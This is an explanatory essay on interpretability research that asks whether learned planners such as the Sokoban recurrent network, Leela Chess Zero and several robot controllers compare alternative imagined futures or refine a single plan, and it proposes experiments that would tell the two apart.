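# Whether learned planners compare alternative imagined futures or refine a single plan

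## How a network can plan, and how researchers look inside it

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out what would follow. For most of the field's history, programmers wrote the planning procedure themselves, telling the program to list the possible moves, predict where each leads, score the results and take the best. Some neural networks now act with similar foresight although nobody wrote such a procedure for them. A learned planner is a network that came to represent and use future actions through training alone.

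One learned planner plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that the network sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each extra step reduces its reward. They explain the circling as a way to gain time to compute, and most of the early circling disappeared when they made the network wait at the start instead. During that time, the network might generate several solutions, evaluate each one and choose the best. Or it might keep a single solution throughout, detect that a box would get stuck in a corner, and revise the part that fails. Both processes would produce the same visible behavior, a pause and then a good move, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

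Whether a network compares imagined futures or refines a single plan matters for attributing goals to it, because one way to identify a network's goals is to find the internal part that scores outcomes and see which outcomes it scores highly. A network that only refines a single plan may have no such part, or may have one that does too little to support the attribution.

### A planner whose designers wrote the comparison

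Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define decision-time planning as selecting immediate actions by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future ones. In background planning, an agent instead consults a model of its world during training to learn better habits. Decision-time planning is easiest to understand in a system whose designers explicitly programmed it to evaluate future actions, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it to play three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules.

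MuZero predicts with three learned functions. The first, $h$, turns recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers that represents the current situation. The second, $g$, takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move and returns the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third, $f$, takes a hidden state and returns a policy, which is a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come (in a board game, who will win). The designers supplied the search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, which calls these functions repeatedly to grow a tree of possible futures.

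Each round of the search, or simulation, starts from the present situation and runs down the tree. At every state $s$ already in the tree it takes the move $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that went through that move, $P$ is the probability that the policy gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 while the counts are small. The first term favours moves with good results so far, and the second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a state that isn't yet in the tree, $g$ and $f$ predict that state, its reward and its value. The search then uses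 the result to update $Q$ and $N$ for every move along the path.

Suppose move A has a policy probability of 0.7, three visits and an average result of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while move B has a probability of 0.3, one visit and an average of 0.5. The formula gives A a score of about 0.84 and B about 0.88, so the search explores B further. If that simulation returns a low value, such as 0.2, B's average falls to 0.35 and its score to about 0.63, and the next simulation goes back to A. MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, then draws its real move with probabilities proportional to the visit counts. The alternative futures, the common scale and the rule for choosing are all explicit in the code, so researchers don't need an experiment to find them.

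Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on Atari games with a single simulation, which amounts to playing straight from the policy. It still played well, and they suggest that the policy had learned to internalise the benefits of search. But we can't tell from the quality of its play whether the network learned to produce the moves a search would have picked without doing anything like searching, or learned something that works like a search inside its own layers.

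### Three kinds of network with no built-in planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the Sokoban network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward without a separate model of its world. They asked whether planning could arise in a general-purpose network, and judged this by the agent's behaviour, including whether it handles new situations, learns from little data and does better with more computing time.

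Sokoban suits the test because mistakes can be permanent. In the version these researchers use, the player moves up, down, left or right in an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off and gets 10 for finishing, with a small penalty for every step. The general form of the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

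Guez and colleagues named their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An encoder first turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers, called channels, for each square. Three recurrent layers then process the grid. Each layer keeps a memory, also a grid, and updates every square using its immediate neighbourhood and a pooled summary of the whole board. The stack of three layers runs three times before each action, and each run is called a tick, so nine layers of computation precede every move. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can keep working on a plan while it acts. The network then produces two outputs, a probability for each move and a value that estimates the reward still to come. Training uses the value to make learning the moves more stable. The value is a single number for the present situation, so its existence does not establish that the network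 scores one route against another.

After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. Architectures modeled on planning algorithms did worse in the same tests. One that simulates futures forward solved 84%, and one built like a search tree solved 57%. When Guez and colleagues forced the trained DRC to stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network gained nothing. These results make it hard to argue that the DRC merely reacts to the current board, but they fit equally well with a network that compares solutions and one that improves a single solution a little at every tick.

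Leela Chess Zero, the second system, learned its skill by imitation. It is a chess engine that normally runs a tree search much like MuZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that guides this search. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and it processes each of the board's 64 squares the way a language model processes a word. In each of its 15 layers, a mechanism called attention lets every square draw information from every other. These layers feed two output stages, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Without any external search, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

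Leela's developers trained this version to match the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run. Those searches compared lines of play (sequences of moves by both sides), which is some reason to suspect that this version learned to do the same, though it could match the results by another method. Unlike the DRC, Leela cannot compute for longer on a hard position, so any planning it does has to fit into one pass through 15 layers.

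Language models are the third kind of system. They are also transformers, but they write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, reading their own output as they go, and their attention at each position cannot use later tokens. A model can weigh alternatives in the text it writes, where anyone can read them. It is harder to tell what happens in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, before it writes a word. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier work by Pal and others, who could to some extent decode upcoming words from the activations at earlier positions. That work did not focus on whether those activations influence the word the model is currently writing, which is the key question for any claim about planning.

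### Reading activations and changing them

The usual tool for decoding is the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. For each possible answer $k$, the probe computes a score $l_k = w_k^\top g$ from the activations $g$ and a list of weights $w_k$, then picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square of a Sokoban board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. To get the right answers, they let the agent play 3,000 levels and recorded what happened on each square. A probe for one square has only 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban itself. They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did much worse. The network's activations therefore hold information about future pushes that a linear readout cannot get from the board.

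A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network does not use. To test whether the network used it, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) edited the activations so that a probe would give a different answer, then checked whether the agent behaved accordingly. They scored the probes by F1, a measure out of 100 that is higher when a probe finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms.

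| What the probe reads | F1 of the probe | Share of edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |

The second row shows that a probe can find information the agent may not use. The probe predicts fairly accurately which box the agent will turn to next, but changing the representation it reads hardly changes what the agent does. The network may compute the choice of box in some other form, and the probe may be picking up a by-product.

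A failed edit is weaker evidence of disuse than it looks, though. Taufeeque and colleagues note that they changed the activations at a single square and left contradictory information on all the others. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later edited individual channels of the same network directly. For the agent's own movements, these edits worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probes under a lenient count that accepts a switch to any workable alternative direction. Some of the apparent disuse was therefore due to imprecise edits.

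Ablation instead removes part of a network to see how performance changes. The 2025 study sorted the DRC's channels into 59 path channels, which mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction, and 37 others. The researchers then wiped the stored value of a group of channels at each step and let the network recompute it from the current board. A wiped channel could still respond to the current board but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next. Wiping the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and wiping the others cut it by 10.5%. Because wiping more channels might do more damage regardless of what they hold, the team also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%. The memory in the path channels therefore matters a good deal to solving the puzzle, although ablation alone does not show how the network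 uses it.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copies the activations at one place from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the output changes a great deal, that place carried information about the detail that the network needed. The choice of detail matters a great deal. Jenner and colleagues wanted changes to a chess position that matter only to a player who looks ahead, so they generated many small alterations, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected a smaller, weaker version of Leela. They then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. This method can test whether activations at the square where a piece will land two moves later influence the move Leela makes now.

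### When such a network counts as planning

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning require an explicit model of the world, which the DRC lacks. Bush and colleagues therefore proposed a looser test with three conditions. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, by any method. The plans must also influence its actions. Their probes provide evidence for the first condition. Their evidence for the third is that their edits made the agent take a longer route than it otherwise would. Their evidence for the second is weaker. In several levels, the plan the probes decode starts as an obvious route that will not work and then changes into one that will, which the researchers call "suggestive" of evaluation.

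On this basis they claim the first evidence from inside a model-free agent that it has learned to plan, and the claim seems fair by their definition. But the definition does not require two plans. Suppose an agent has a single route in mind for a box. It predicts that the third push would run the box into a wall, so it drops the end of the route, finds a way round and follows it. That agent has formed a plan, evaluated it by its consequences and acted on it, without ever having a second plan to compare it with. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest value. Passing the test for planning therefore does not show whether an agent searches in that sense.

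## What counts as comparing futures and what counts as correcting one plan

An agent can pass Bush and colleagues' test for planning with a single plan, and a language model can meet two published definitions of planning the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) requires a model to hold an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and a context in which the word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires a representation of a future token that is active early and influences every token leading up to it. Both definitions require more than a successful probe, because the representation must have a causal effect. But neither requires the model to represent an alternative word, so comparison needs its own definition.

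### Conditions for each process

A candidate future is a represented course of action together with at least some of its predicted results. A system compares candidate futures when it meets four conditions:

1. It represents at least two candidate futures for the same decision, at once or in turn.
2. Each candidate gets a score that depends on its predicted result.
3. The scores share a scale, so a higher score means a better future whichever candidate it belongs to.
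4. Changing a score can change which candidate the system chooses.

Some robot controllers make good reference cases, because their designers wrote the selection procedure themselves. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*, start from a policy that imitates expert demonstrations. In the version they call GPC-RANK, the policy proposes $K$ short action sequences $a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(K)}$. A world model $W$ predicts what would follow each of them from the current situation $I$, and a reward model $R$ scores each prediction. The robot then carries out the proposal

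$$k^\star = \arg\max_{k} R\big(W(I, a^{(k)})\big).$$

GPC-RANK meets all four conditions. It has $K$ candidate futures, $R$ receives only their predicted results, the same $R$ scores all of them, and raising one score above the rest changes what the robot does.

Single-plan refinement has four matching conditions:

1. The system holds one plan at a time, and a revised version replaces the old one.
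2. A signal that depends on the plan's predicted result marks a fault or a gap, such as a push that would run a box into a wall.
3. The system does not set that signal against the score of a rival plan. The signal can be a simple alarm, or a number that shows how far the plan falls short.
4. Changing the signal changes the plan. If a researcher suppresses the signal, a faulty plan survives, and if the researcher triggers it falsely, the system alters a sound plan.

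Qi and colleagues also built a version called GPC-OPT, which takes one proposal and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the predicted reward:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,\nabla_a R\big(W(I,a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. GPC-OPT uses the same kind of world model and reward model as GPC-RANK, but it never has a second proposal to choose. Finding an evaluator inside a network therefore doesn't tell us which of the two processes the network runs.

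### Two routes with different payoffs

Suppose an agent can take route A, which is 4 steps long and ends in a reward of 10, or route B, which is 8 steps long and ends in a reward of 15. Each step has a penalty of 0.1, so A is worth $10 - 0.4 = 9.6$ and B is worth $15 - 0.8 = 14.2$. Suppose also that the agent's network works out one step of a route per tick of internal computation.

A comparer scores both routes and takes B. In first-to-finish selection, the first route completed suppresses the others, regardless of its value. Route A is complete after 4 ticks and B would need 8, so this system takes A. A refiner that started with A finds no fault in it and keeps it. The table shows what each system would choose in the original situation and after each of three separate changes to it.

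| Change | Comparison | First-to-finish selection | Refinement, starting from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | A | A |
| Route A blocked | B | B | B |
| Reward of B cut to 10 | A | A | A |
| Route A held back by 5 ticks | B | B | A |

When something blocks A, all three systems take B. The comparer would have taken B anyway, the first-to-finish system never completes A, and the refiner detects the obstacle and changes its plan until it reaches B. Recovery from an obstacle therefore doesn't show which of the three mechanisms a system uses, even though it can look like weighing alternatives.

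Cutting B's reward also leaves all three systems with the same choice, but this time only the comparer has switched, so the change from the original choice is what identifies it. The comparer should switch when B's reward falls below 10.4, the value at which the two routes are worth the same. If A is held back by 5 ticks, B finishes first, and only the first-to-finish system switches.

Several other observations are only weak evidence of comparison. Choosing B in the original situation is consistent with comparison, but a refiner that happened to start with B would also keep it. A preference for short routes is weak evidence when the rewards are equal. If both routes ended in a reward of 10, they would be worth 9.6 and 9.2, and all three systems would take A. Sokoban has this problem because every target gives the same reward. Decoding both routes from a network's activations would be evidence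 against single-plan refinement, but it would not distinguish comparison from first-to-finish selection.

Better play with more thinking time is also ambiguous evidence, since a comparer could use the extra ticks to complete B and a refiner could use them to repair a faulty first plan. Qi and colleagues tested both approaches in a simulated task of pushing an object into a target position, scored by the overlap between the object and its target. The imitating policy alone scored 0.812, GPC-RANK scored 0.898 by choosing among 100 proposals, and GPC-OPT scored 0.886 by refining one proposal 30 times. Those scores alone don't show which controller compared alternatives.

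He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, demonstrate the general problem in small networks whose workings they could calculate exactly. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also constructed two systems, one recurrent and one a simple chain, with identical outputs for every input after a set delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay could not tell the two apart, however many were run. Recording from one internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

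A planner that compares futures and one that refines a single plan respond differently to some inputs, so changing a payoff can reveal more than those input–output trials could. But a network trained on enough levels with varying rewards might learn to switch routes at 10.4 without representing either route. Showing that it compares futures requires examining how it computes its scores.

### Scores that do not depend on a predicted result

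A policy that only ranks actions fails the second condition because it can rank them without representing where any of them leads. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to moving up and 0.3 to moving left. These probabilities share a scale, and changing them would change the move, but the policy can compute them from the present situation alone.

*Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) includes a control experiment relevant to this distinction. Its world model, TabWM, simulates 64 legal three-step action sequences and scores each imagined trajectory by its state changes and action costs. In the no-change control, the predicted state never changes, so the sequences can differ only in their costs. The full model ranked the sequences better than the controls did, which indicates that the predicted consequences contributed to the ranking. A similar control for a learned planner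 would keep its candidate moves but remove their predicted results.

*PlanDiv* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot controller that clearly generates alternatives and chooses among them, but it is less clear that its scores depend on predicted results. The controller takes camera images and a written instruction. A small planning module produces $K$ latent plans, vectors that stand for different ways of proceeding. A shared decoder turns each plan into a chunk of eight consecutive robot actions, and the robot executes the chunk with the highest score. In simulated chains of five tasks, the robot completed an average of 3.74 tasks per chain with one candidate, 4.02 with four, and 4.13 with eight.

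The alternatives also helped on a physical robot arm, mainly where a task had more than one solution. On two such tasks, PlanDiv succeeded in 51 of 54 trials, against 40 of 54 for a controller that produces a single output. On a task with one solution, the two controllers were nearly equal, with 25 and 24 successes in 25 trials. These results fit the idea that the benefit comes from having different routes available.

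PlanDiv meets the first, third and fourth conditions, at least if a chunk of actions counts as a candidate. It is doubtful that it meets the second. By default, a chunk's score is the average log-probability that the decoder gave to its tokens, which measures how well the chunk fits what the network learned from demonstrations. A chunk that fits well will often succeed, because the demonstrators tended to do things that work, but PlanDiv does not predict where the arm or the objects will end up. Zhang and colleagues also tried a score that includes a learned value, but that value estimates how well the decoder would reconstruct an expert's chunk, not what the chunk would lead to. PlanDiv therefore clearly compares candidate actions, but GPC-RANK is a clearer case of comparing futures.

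A score can also depend on predicted results without measuring how good they are. The robot controller in *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) predicts the consequences of several proposed action chunks and uses consensus among those futures to pick one. If seven of ten proposals followed route A in the earlier example, a consensus rule could favor A despite its lower payoff. This controller compares futures, and its scores control its choice, but they measure agreement. A researcher who found such scores in a learned network could easily mistake them for estimates of value.

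### Borderline search procedures

A backtracking search counts as single-plan refinement. It extends one route until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last fork and tries another branch. It may represent many candidate futures in turn, but it checks only whether each one is a dead end and stops at the first that isn't. If it tries A first in the two-route example, it returns A without exploring B, so no change to B's reward could affect the result.

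A small change would turn this search into comparison. The search could continue after finding A, keep A's score of 9.6 in memory, and replace A with B when B scored 14.2. It would still work on one route at a time. To distinguish the modified search from the original, someone watching routes appear and disappear in a network's activations would need to find out whether a score carries over from one route to the next.

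Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) list four key components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model that defines which states each action can reach, a heuristic that determines what to explore next, and a value function that selects a plan once the search ends. A simple backtracking search needs only the first three, because it has no alternative plans to choose from when it stops. Even detailed evidence that a network represents states and extends paths in a sensible order therefore does not establish that it compares the finished paths.

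Hill-climbing makes a small variation on the current plan, scores both versions and keeps the better one. This meets the four conditions for comparison, but the two candidates are nearly identical. Starting from route A, a hill-climber might consider a version with one extra step, score it at 9.5 and reject it. If every small variation on A is worse than A, it keeps A and never considers B, which its evaluator would score at 14.2. It is fairest to call this local comparison and to say how far apart the candidates are.

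PlanDiv offers a way to measure that distance. Zhang and colleagues generated some candidates by resampling under one latent plan and others under a different plan each. Candidates from one plan differed in 18% of their tokens, and candidates from different plans in 30%. At least one of eight candidates would have succeeded in 86.1% of starting situations when all eight came from one plan, and in 92.1% when each came from a different plan. A system that compares variations on one route still benefits, but it can't choose a route that none of its candidates follows.

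GPC-OPT is a gradient version of hill-climbing. It doesn't score a second version of the plan, because the slope of the predicted reward already indicates which way to adjust the first, so it counts as refinement guided by an evaluator. Following a slope also requires more of the evaluator than ranking does, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, explain. They write a plan's predicted cost $\hat{C}$ as its true cost $C$ minus an error $\epsilon$, which they call optimism:

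$$\hat{C}(a) = C(a) - \epsilon(a).$$

Refinement can lower the predicted cost by lowering the true cost or by raising $\epsilon$, the amount by which the prediction underestimates the true cost. Only the first improves the plan. An error that is the same for every candidate in a fixed set doesn't change their ranking, but refinement can move the plan toward places where the error is largest.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, keeping the predictor fixed. They ran gradient refinement from 720 situations, executed the plans, and measured how far from the goal they ended. This error averaged 25.3 before refinement, 23.0 after 10 adjustments, and 23.4 after 90, although the predicted error kept falling. Using the same predictor to choose the best of 100 unrefined proposals gave an error of 20.2.

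In another test, the predictor ranked eight plans at a time. Among plans that had already gone through long refinement, it identified the best one in 12.0% of cases, where guessing would give 12.5%. Among fresh proposals, it identified the best one in 22.0% of cases. An evaluator can therefore be useful for choosing among plans but a poor guide for improving them, and whether it can rank plans at all depends on how they were produced.

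The system that Liu and colleagues built on this finding can briefly refine all its candidate plans and then choose the one with the lowest predicted cost. For a mixed system like this, it makes more sense to classify each step as comparing or refining than to classify the whole system. A related contrast appears in diffusion models, which form a plan by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 of these models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and found that producing plans without guidance and then selecting one can work better than guiding a plan while it forms.

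The cross-entropy method mixes comparison and refinement more thoroughly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes the method as drawing hundreds or thousands of candidate action sequences from a probability distribution, scoring each with a world model, and using the scores to refine the distribution before drawing again. Each round meets the first three conditions for comparison. Between rounds, the method refines a distribution over plans, so it isn't single-plan refinement in the sense used here. The fourth condition holds only loosely, because one candidate has limited influence. If the method kept the best 30 of 300 sequences and averaged them, changing one score might replace one sequence in that average, which would shift the next round only slightly. A researcher who edited a single score and saw no change in the system's action could wrongly conclude that the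 scores had no effect.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, ran a planner of this kind on a pushing task with two budgets. It scored 2,400 sequences per decision with 8 rounds and 9,000 with 30. Both versions succeeded 96% of the time, although they followed different trajectories. A success rate therefore wouldn't show how many futures a planner had compared, even when the number differs almost fourfold.

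Dynamic programming compares without building whole routes. It works backward from the rewards and gives each state the value of the best that can follow from it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \big[r(s,a) + V(s')\big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. In the example, the state one step along A gets a value of 9.7 and the state one step along B gets 14.3. After subtracting the cost of the first step, the system compares 9.6 with 14.2 and takes B. These scores depend on predicted results, share a scale and control the choice. But the system doesn't represent the eight steps of B as a course of action. It has a first step and a total, which is barely a candidate future, so dynamic programming meets the first condition only in a thin sense.

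This borderline case is relevant to the Sokoban network because Taufeeque and colleagues liken the activations in its path channels to a Q function, which gives a value to each action in each state. Even if the likeness were exact, it would show that the network compares actions at particular squares, but not that it compares whole routes.

### Experiments that would separate the mechanisms

The most direct experiment is to change the predicted payoff of one candidate route while keeping its length, moves and timing the same. In a learned network, researchers can do this by editing the activations that encode the payoff, provided they can find them. If they lower the chosen route's payoff and the network switches to another available route just as that route's payoff becomes higher, this is evidence that the network compares routes. Editing the activations is better than changing the reward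 in the input, because the network might have learned to respond directly to different rewards without comparing routes.

Adding the same amount to every candidate's score is a useful control. It leaves a comparer's ranking unchanged, but a system that checks its plan against a fixed requirement might accept a plan it would otherwise have repaired. Testing both changes helps establish that the scores matter relative to one another, as the third condition requires.

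A system can compare futures badly, so researchers should judge its choice against the network's own scores. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied robot models that generate an action together with a visual prediction of its consequences. They sampled several actions from the same state and checked which one actually led to the best result. Choosing by the scores they tested achieved little of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. Checking only whether such a system picked the option with the best real outcome might therefore miss a comparison.

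Delaying the planning of one candidate route tests whether the network picks whichever route it finishes planning first. The delay should not change the route's predicted payoff. The network must also have enough time to finish planning both routes before it acts. Otherwise, even a network that compares routes could take the one it finished planning first, because the other has no score yet. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on the Sokoban network by giving the longer of two routes a head start.

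Removing the selection step shows whether the system benefits from choosing among candidates or just from producing several. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making PlanDiv pick at random from its four candidates. The average number of completed tasks fell from 4.02 to 3.71, about the same as with a single candidate. A similar test in a learned network would ablate the connections that let one candidate suppress another. If two complete routes then both stayed active, it would be hard to argue that the network refines a single plan. But one route also suppresses the rest in first-to-finish selection, so this experiment needs to be combined with a change of payoff.

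Activation patching can test whether a score depends on a predicted result. Researchers would keep route B's planned moves the same but replace its predicted ending with one copied from a run in which B leads to a reward of only 5. If the planner compares futures, B's score should fall from 14.2 to 4.2, and the planner should switch to A. If the score stays the same, it probably reflects something about the moves themselves, such as how common they were in training.

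Patching in a different plan is easier but less informative. Zhang and colleagues replaced PlanDiv's latent plan while keeping all the decoder's random numbers fixed, and the outcome of the task changed in 16.2% of situations. Changing only the random numbers changed the outcome in 7.2%. The plan clearly influences what the robot does, but this doesn't show that PlanDiv compares plans, because a system that refines a single plan would also be influenced by that plan.

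Failing to find a rival plan is hard to interpret, because the rival may be in a part of the network that nobody recorded. In a study of a four-unit network, He and colleagues left one unit unrecorded and examined integrated information, a measure of how strongly a system's parts work as a whole. Networks that differed on this measure by up to 1.13 bits, out of a maximum of 1.21, produced identical recordings of single updates, so more data of the same kind would not have told them apart. In networks with two hidden units, some mechanisms remained indistinguishable even in longer recordings, until He and colleagues set one hidden unit directly. If researchers find no second route in a learned planner's labeled channels, that is weak evidence against comparison until they have also intervened on the unlabeled ones.

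## How the Sokoban network settles on one of two routes

In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network draws a path one square at a time from both ends, with one piece growing forward from a box and another growing back from a target. On an open board, pieces can grow along several routes at once, but the agent has to push the box along one of them. The researchers also found the mechanism that selects the route and traced it to particular weights. This mechanism is a serious candidate for a learned comparison of futures, because two routes are present together and only one survives.

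### Two equal routes and one survivor

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. The network has separate path channels for each direction, so the researchers added the activations of a box-down channel to those of a box-right channel and viewed the sum as a map of the board. Both routes are visible on this map before the agent's first move because the encoder already marks squares near the box and the target. On the box's own square, the down and right channels begin with similar activations, but four ticks later, just before the agent's second move, the down channel dominates.

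The network settles on one route through the connections between its channels. At each square, each direction's activation strengthens itself and weakens those of the other directions. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens very large and very small inputs, then pushes the leading direction towards fully on and the others towards off. Over a few ticks, this comes close to picking the direction with the highest activation. If the directions are exactly level, the weights break the tie, because down strengthens itself slightly more than right does.

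A toy version with invented weights shows how quickly a small advantage grows. Let $x_D$ and $x_R$ be the activations for down and right at the box's square, each kept between 0 and 1, and update them together by

$$x_D \leftarrow 1.6\,x_D - 0.5\,x_R, \qquad x_R \leftarrow 1.5\,x_R - 0.5\,x_D.$$

If down and right both start at 0.5, their values are 0.55 and 0.50 after the first update, about 0.77 and 0.40 after the third, and 1 and 0 after the fifth. If right starts at 0.6 instead, it wins despite its weaker self-support. The equations amplify whichever number is larger and contain no reward or prediction, so whether the network compares futures depends on what the starting numbers represent.

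To test the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero. The losing route then stayed active alongside the winning one. In the toy version, removing the two terms with 0.5 similarly lets both activations climb to 1. The result counts against pure single-plan refinement. The test used only one purpose-built level, but the connections it removed are among the network's ordinary weights, which apply at every square of every level.

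Two directions active on one square can also belong to the same plan, because two boxes may have to cross that square at different times, one going right and the other going down later. The network keeps moves planned for roughly the next ten steps in short-term channels and later moves in long-term ones, and only the short-term channels inhibit each other. The later downward push can therefore stay in a long-term channel while the short-term channel for the pending push to the right inhibits the short-term down channel. Once the agent has pushed right, the inhibition ends and the downward push moves into the short-term channel. The agent carries out both pushes, so inhibition also helps put moves in order, and anyone who decodes two directions at a square has to check that they are alternatives for the same push before treating them as rivals.

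The winner-takes-all mechanism is in place by 19 million of the 2,000 million training steps, about 1% of the way through. For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues found in their 2024 study that most of the network's benefit from extra thinking time developed within the first 70 million steps. Most of the networks they later examined from other random starting points also show the winner-takes-all pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

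In the 2024 study, the researchers found no sign of simultaneous plans and couldn't find a separate value for each plan, so they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. Their method was poorly suited to detecting a brief contest between routes. They trained the probes to predict moves that the agent later made, so a route that the network considered and dropped would count as an error. They also left out the first five steps of every episode because the plan was still forming, and on the level with two equal routes the contest ends well before those steps are over. In one level, their probe first predicted that a box would go down and right, then switched to a different route. They took this as some evidence that the network considers multiple plans, but the switch could be the end of a contest between two routes or the repair of a single one.

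That study also included a level where the agent itself, rather than a box, has two equally good routes. The agent goes right for three steps, returns to the start and then goes left, which wastes six steps and 0.6 points. When the researchers edited the activations on the first step to favor one side, the agent went straight that way, so a small edit is evidently enough to settle a near tie. If the unedited agent had scored both routes and found them equal, it would be odd for it to turn back, because that only loses more points. The reversal fits better with two closely matched activations, one of which overtakes the other late. Taufeeque and colleagues did not trace the reversal to particular weights, so this explanation remains a guess.

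### What the stronger activation measures

The most informative experiment, by Taufeeque and colleagues, used a level where a box can reach its target by a left-hand route of 13 squares or a right-hand route of 7. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting activations, then let the network complete them. The box had not moved, so it still had the full 13 or 7 squares to travel.

| Squares still to draw on the 13-square route | Squares still to draw on the 7-square route | Winner |
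|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13-square route |
| 3 | 2 | 7-square route |

The training reward favors the short route. If the level has a single box, the last push earns 11 points, 1 for reaching the target and 10 for finishing. Each step loses 0.1 points, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step. If we count only pushes as steps, the short route is worth about 8.5 points at the start and the long one about 6.5. A planner that compared the two by expected reward would take the short route in both trials, regardless of how much of each route was already drawn.

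The network seems to choose the route that reaches the target first, and to break ties by activation. In the first trial, both routes reached the target together and the network took the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the long route won because it reached the target with higher activation. In the second trial, the long route arrived one square late, and the short route, already complete, suppressed it. The number of squares already drawn can't explain both outcomes, because the long route started with more in both trials (11 against 5 in the first and 10 against 5 in the second).

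Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that in this case the network puts finding a valid plan quickly ahead of finding a short one. Two trials on one level, both with artificial starting activations, are limited evidence for that. Testing a mirror image of the level would help, because the self-support weights differ between directions, and that alone may have given the left-hand route an advantage. Another useful test would give the long route a clear lead, for example by starting it one square from completion and the short route three squares away. If the network selects whichever route is completed first, the long route should win easily, whereas a planner that compared the routes by reward would still choose the short one.

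In ordinary play the network usually takes the short route, and the way it draws paths is enough to explain why. Each convolution, the operation that updates a square from its immediate neighbors, can extend a path by only one square. Drawn from both ends, a 7-square route is complete after about four extensions and a 13-square route after about seven. The short route is finished first unless the long one has a head start, so an agent that takes the first complete route will appear to minimise its steps. A separate penalty for length would therefore have added little during training. The first route completed could be the longer one if part of it were left over from an earlier plan, because the network's memory carries over from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues created such a situation artificially, but how often it arises in normal play is an open question.

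The strength of an activation also depends on things that have little to do with where a route leads. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are larger than those that turn it. In another level, a path growing back from the target reaches a fork where it can go straight or turn. The larger weights give the straight branch a much higher activation, so it wins at once, although it leads the network into a wall. At that point, neither branch had reached anything that could make it good or bad.

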